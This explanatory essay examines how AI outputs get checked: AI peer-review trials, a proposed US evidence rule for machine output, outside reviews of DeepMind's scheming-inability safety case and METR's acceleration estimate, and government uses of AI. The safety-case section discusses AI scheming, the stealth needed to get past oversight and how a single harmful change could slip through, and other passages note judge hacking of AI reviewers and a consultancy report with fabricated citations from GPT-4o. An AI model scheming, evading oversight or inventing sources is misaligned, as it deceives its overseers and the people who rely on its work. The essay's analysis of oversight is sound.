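The largest published trial of AI reviewers took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under $1 each. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code to test the mathematics, and criticised its own draft before finishing. Each review was labelled as AI-written and appeared beside at least two human reviews. It gave no score or recommendation, and people made every decision.

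In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, but respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. Of those who commented on an AI review, 53.9% found it useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed the AI review included a concern a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it omitted something a human would probably have noticed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

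The survey measures opinions about errors, not how many errors the system found. Participation was voluntary, and the survey received only about one response for every eleven AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers with planted weaknesses. It did substantially better than an AI model asked for a review in the ordinary way, which shows the value of the five stages but not whether the system outperforms human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a small direct comparison, in which one of 79 human reviews at a machine learning conference caught a planted flaw that GPT-4 could identify.

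*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that, unlike the early trials at medical journals, included sound papers. The researchers gave AI reviewers 45 papers with planted errors and 15 clean ones in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning. Three models from different companies then judged whether each review had caught each planted error, and all three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. Kohli found that unanimity among models can be misleading, but this task was fairly easy because the judges were told what the error was. It is harder to decide whether a complaint about a clean paper is mistaken, and the researchers gave that job to another AI model.

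AI reviewers also tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0% in the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. An editor with two human reviews might therefore learn more by adding one AI review than by replacing both humans with AI. Still, some of the variety among human reviewers may be the inconsistency that the NeurIPS experiments measured, so low overlap helps only if the different points are good.

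Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors, let AI reviewers reject papers. Three models scored 253 submissions from 1 to 6, and only the 79 with an average of at least 4 went to human experts, who accepted 48 of them, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). The experts did not see the AI reviews, so they judged those papers independently, but they did not review the other 174. If they would have accepted 10% of those, the AI reviewers wrongly rejected about 17. The conference could have estimated the number by sending the experts a random sample of the rejected papers.

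Some researchers want separate journals for science done by machines. AiraXiv, a platform for both human and AI authors, returns AI reviews in about ten hours, and authors can then revise and resubmit. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that, at a conference held on the platform, AI scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human experts' decisions, so they accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Quick revision helps authors fix mistakes, but it also lets them adjust a paper until the AI reviewer scores it highly, which can turn into judge hacking.

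*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes stronger safeguards and describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents meant to test several of those safeguards. Operators, the people or organisations running the agents, would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. If each paper needed three reviews, an operator would have to supply three for every paper submitted, so reviewing would keep pace with writing. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and would record their judgments before seeing the others. The journal would publish any sound result and judge its importance separately. Törnberg acknowledges that credits could encourage careless reviews or collusion, and suggests reviewing the reviews. That helps only if somebody eventually compares some of the reviews with a known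 answer.

Better evidence is coming from randomised experiments. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML ran one on AI use in reviewing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that NeurIPS has randomly assigned its 2026 reviewers to work without AI, use it freely, or use it in a structured way. The paper argues that no AI system should influence acceptance until its operators have shown that authors cannot easily manipulate it.

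### Machine evidence in court

American courts have a gap in their rules for machine-generated evidence. Rule 702 sets a reliability test for expert witnesses, but a party might offer a program's output without an expert to testify about it. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposal, a court could admit such output only if it met Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt. The committee voted 8 to 1, with the Justice Department opposed, to ask for public comments, and accepted them until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, on the normal timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

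Some critics think Rule 702 and the existing authenticity rules are sufficient. Others fear that the new rule would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. The exemption is also vague, because many ordinary instruments now contain complicated software.

The second objection, that a lawyer cannot question a program about its assumptions, seems the most serious. Access to the program could partly address it, because an expert for the other side could run the program on cases with known answers or vary irrelevant details to see whether its answer changes. Under the proposed rule, a judge would decide whether such testing was adequate, but few of the state judges surveyed in 2001 clearly understood error rates.

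British researchers plan to test AI evidence in two mock criminal trials, in late 2026 and 2027. The project, PROBabLE Futures, first asked experts from policing, law, psychology and the AI industry what was likely to matter. These experts worried less about the algorithms than about the investigation around them, the researchers report in a piece for RAi UK, which funds the project. A long argument over a face recognition program could distract a jury from how little other evidence the police had gathered.

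The experts were more comfortable with AI transcription than with a program that identifies an object from a witness's description. Anyone can compare a transcript with the recording, while the object identification depends on a description that may be wrong. The experts also expected a tool's credibility to depend on whether someone could explain it to a jury. They may be right, but although making tools explainable is a goal, this is also a concern, because a tool can be easy to explain and still be inaccurate. Two mock trials are too few to measure how often juries go wrong, but they could show whether lawyers know what to ask and whether the police have the testing records to answer.

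### What outside reviewers of AI companies can see

AI developers also give advice, for example when they tell governments that a system is safe enough to use. To check this advice, outsiders need evidence that the developers control. Two reviews in 2026 were limited in different ways.

One concerned a safety case, the kind of argument for a system's safety that Buhl and colleagues sketched. Google DeepMind had published it in 2025 and argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company claimed that to do this, an AI system would need both the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans and enough awareness of its own situation. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. DeepMind supported the case with tests of the model on related tasks.

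*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. They concentrated on the premise that severe harm requires stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found little evidence for this and offered counterexamples that involved no deception. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

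The first example is stronger than the second, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe financial damage. They chose their own threshold because DeepMind's paper had not defined severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both examples were accidents, whereas its argument was about a system acting on purpose. But a system trying to cause such a failure would need to get only one harmful change through, not conceal its actions many times. The objection therefore weakens the safety case even if every test of the model was accurate.

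The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond an initial clarification and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. They did not have its hazard analysis, a description of the tools and safeguards around the model, or details of which teams would use it. They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case in deciding to release the model. Their review came out about a year after people started using Gemini 2.5 Pro. It narrowed what a careful reader should conclude from the argument, but there is no sign that it affected the release.

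In November 2026, METR used internal data from Anthropic to assess the pace of the company's AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

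Readers of METR's assessment have to take its central estimate largely on trust. They are still better off than if Anthropic had published its own figure, because somebody outside the company saw the unpublished evidence and could say how important it was. METR also disagreed with the company, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, so the timing does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's estimate without making the evidence public.

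Both reviews depended on the developer's cooperation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but disputes over publishing the findings soon followed. American states have started to set their own terms. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits of catastrophic risks. California will certify independent evaluators, but its law does not require developers to use them.

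### Officials checking AI output

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. An inventory does not show how well officials check the AI's output, and few evaluations of this have been published. Intelligence agencies seem to have released none showing how often their analysts catch an AI system's mistakes.

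In one of the better-documented cases, the Scottish Government in 2025 used Consult, an AI tool built by the British government, to analyse more than 2,000 responses to a public consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult proposed a list of themes, officials revised it, and the tool sorted the responses by theme. Because this was its first live use, officials also reviewed every response themselves. They agreed with its sorting most of the time, and the British government said the disagreements made a negligible difference to the ranking of the themes.

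This was direct verification, since an official can read a response and judge whether the label fits. Checking every response uses up much of the time the tool is supposed to save, so a department could instead check a random sample. If 10% of the labels were wrong, 200 checks would usually estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. Neither approach would show whether a ranking of themes is a good basis for policy, because one unusual response might contain the most important objection.

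The consulting firm Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 for a report on the automated system behind welfare penalties. The department published the report in 2025, and an outside reader, the University of Sydney legal scholar Chris Rudge, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and refunded part of the fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

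Neither the firm nor the department caught errors that anyone could have found by looking up the references. Rudge caught them because the report was public and he knew the field. Correcting the references did not show whether the recommendations were sound, and a report with accurate citations and a poor argument would probably have attracted no attention.

Caputo proposes that courts reviewing an American agency's decision should give weight to whether the agency has audited its AI systems properly. Each system would have a file recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and a significant change to the model could require a new procedure. Judges already rely on other people's expertise in technical cases. During the Supreme Court's deliberations on a 1984 air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Under Caputo's proposal,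 a judge in that position would rely on the auditor instead. That would be an improvement if the auditors had tested the system on the kind of decisions the agency makes and the agency could not choose its auditors.
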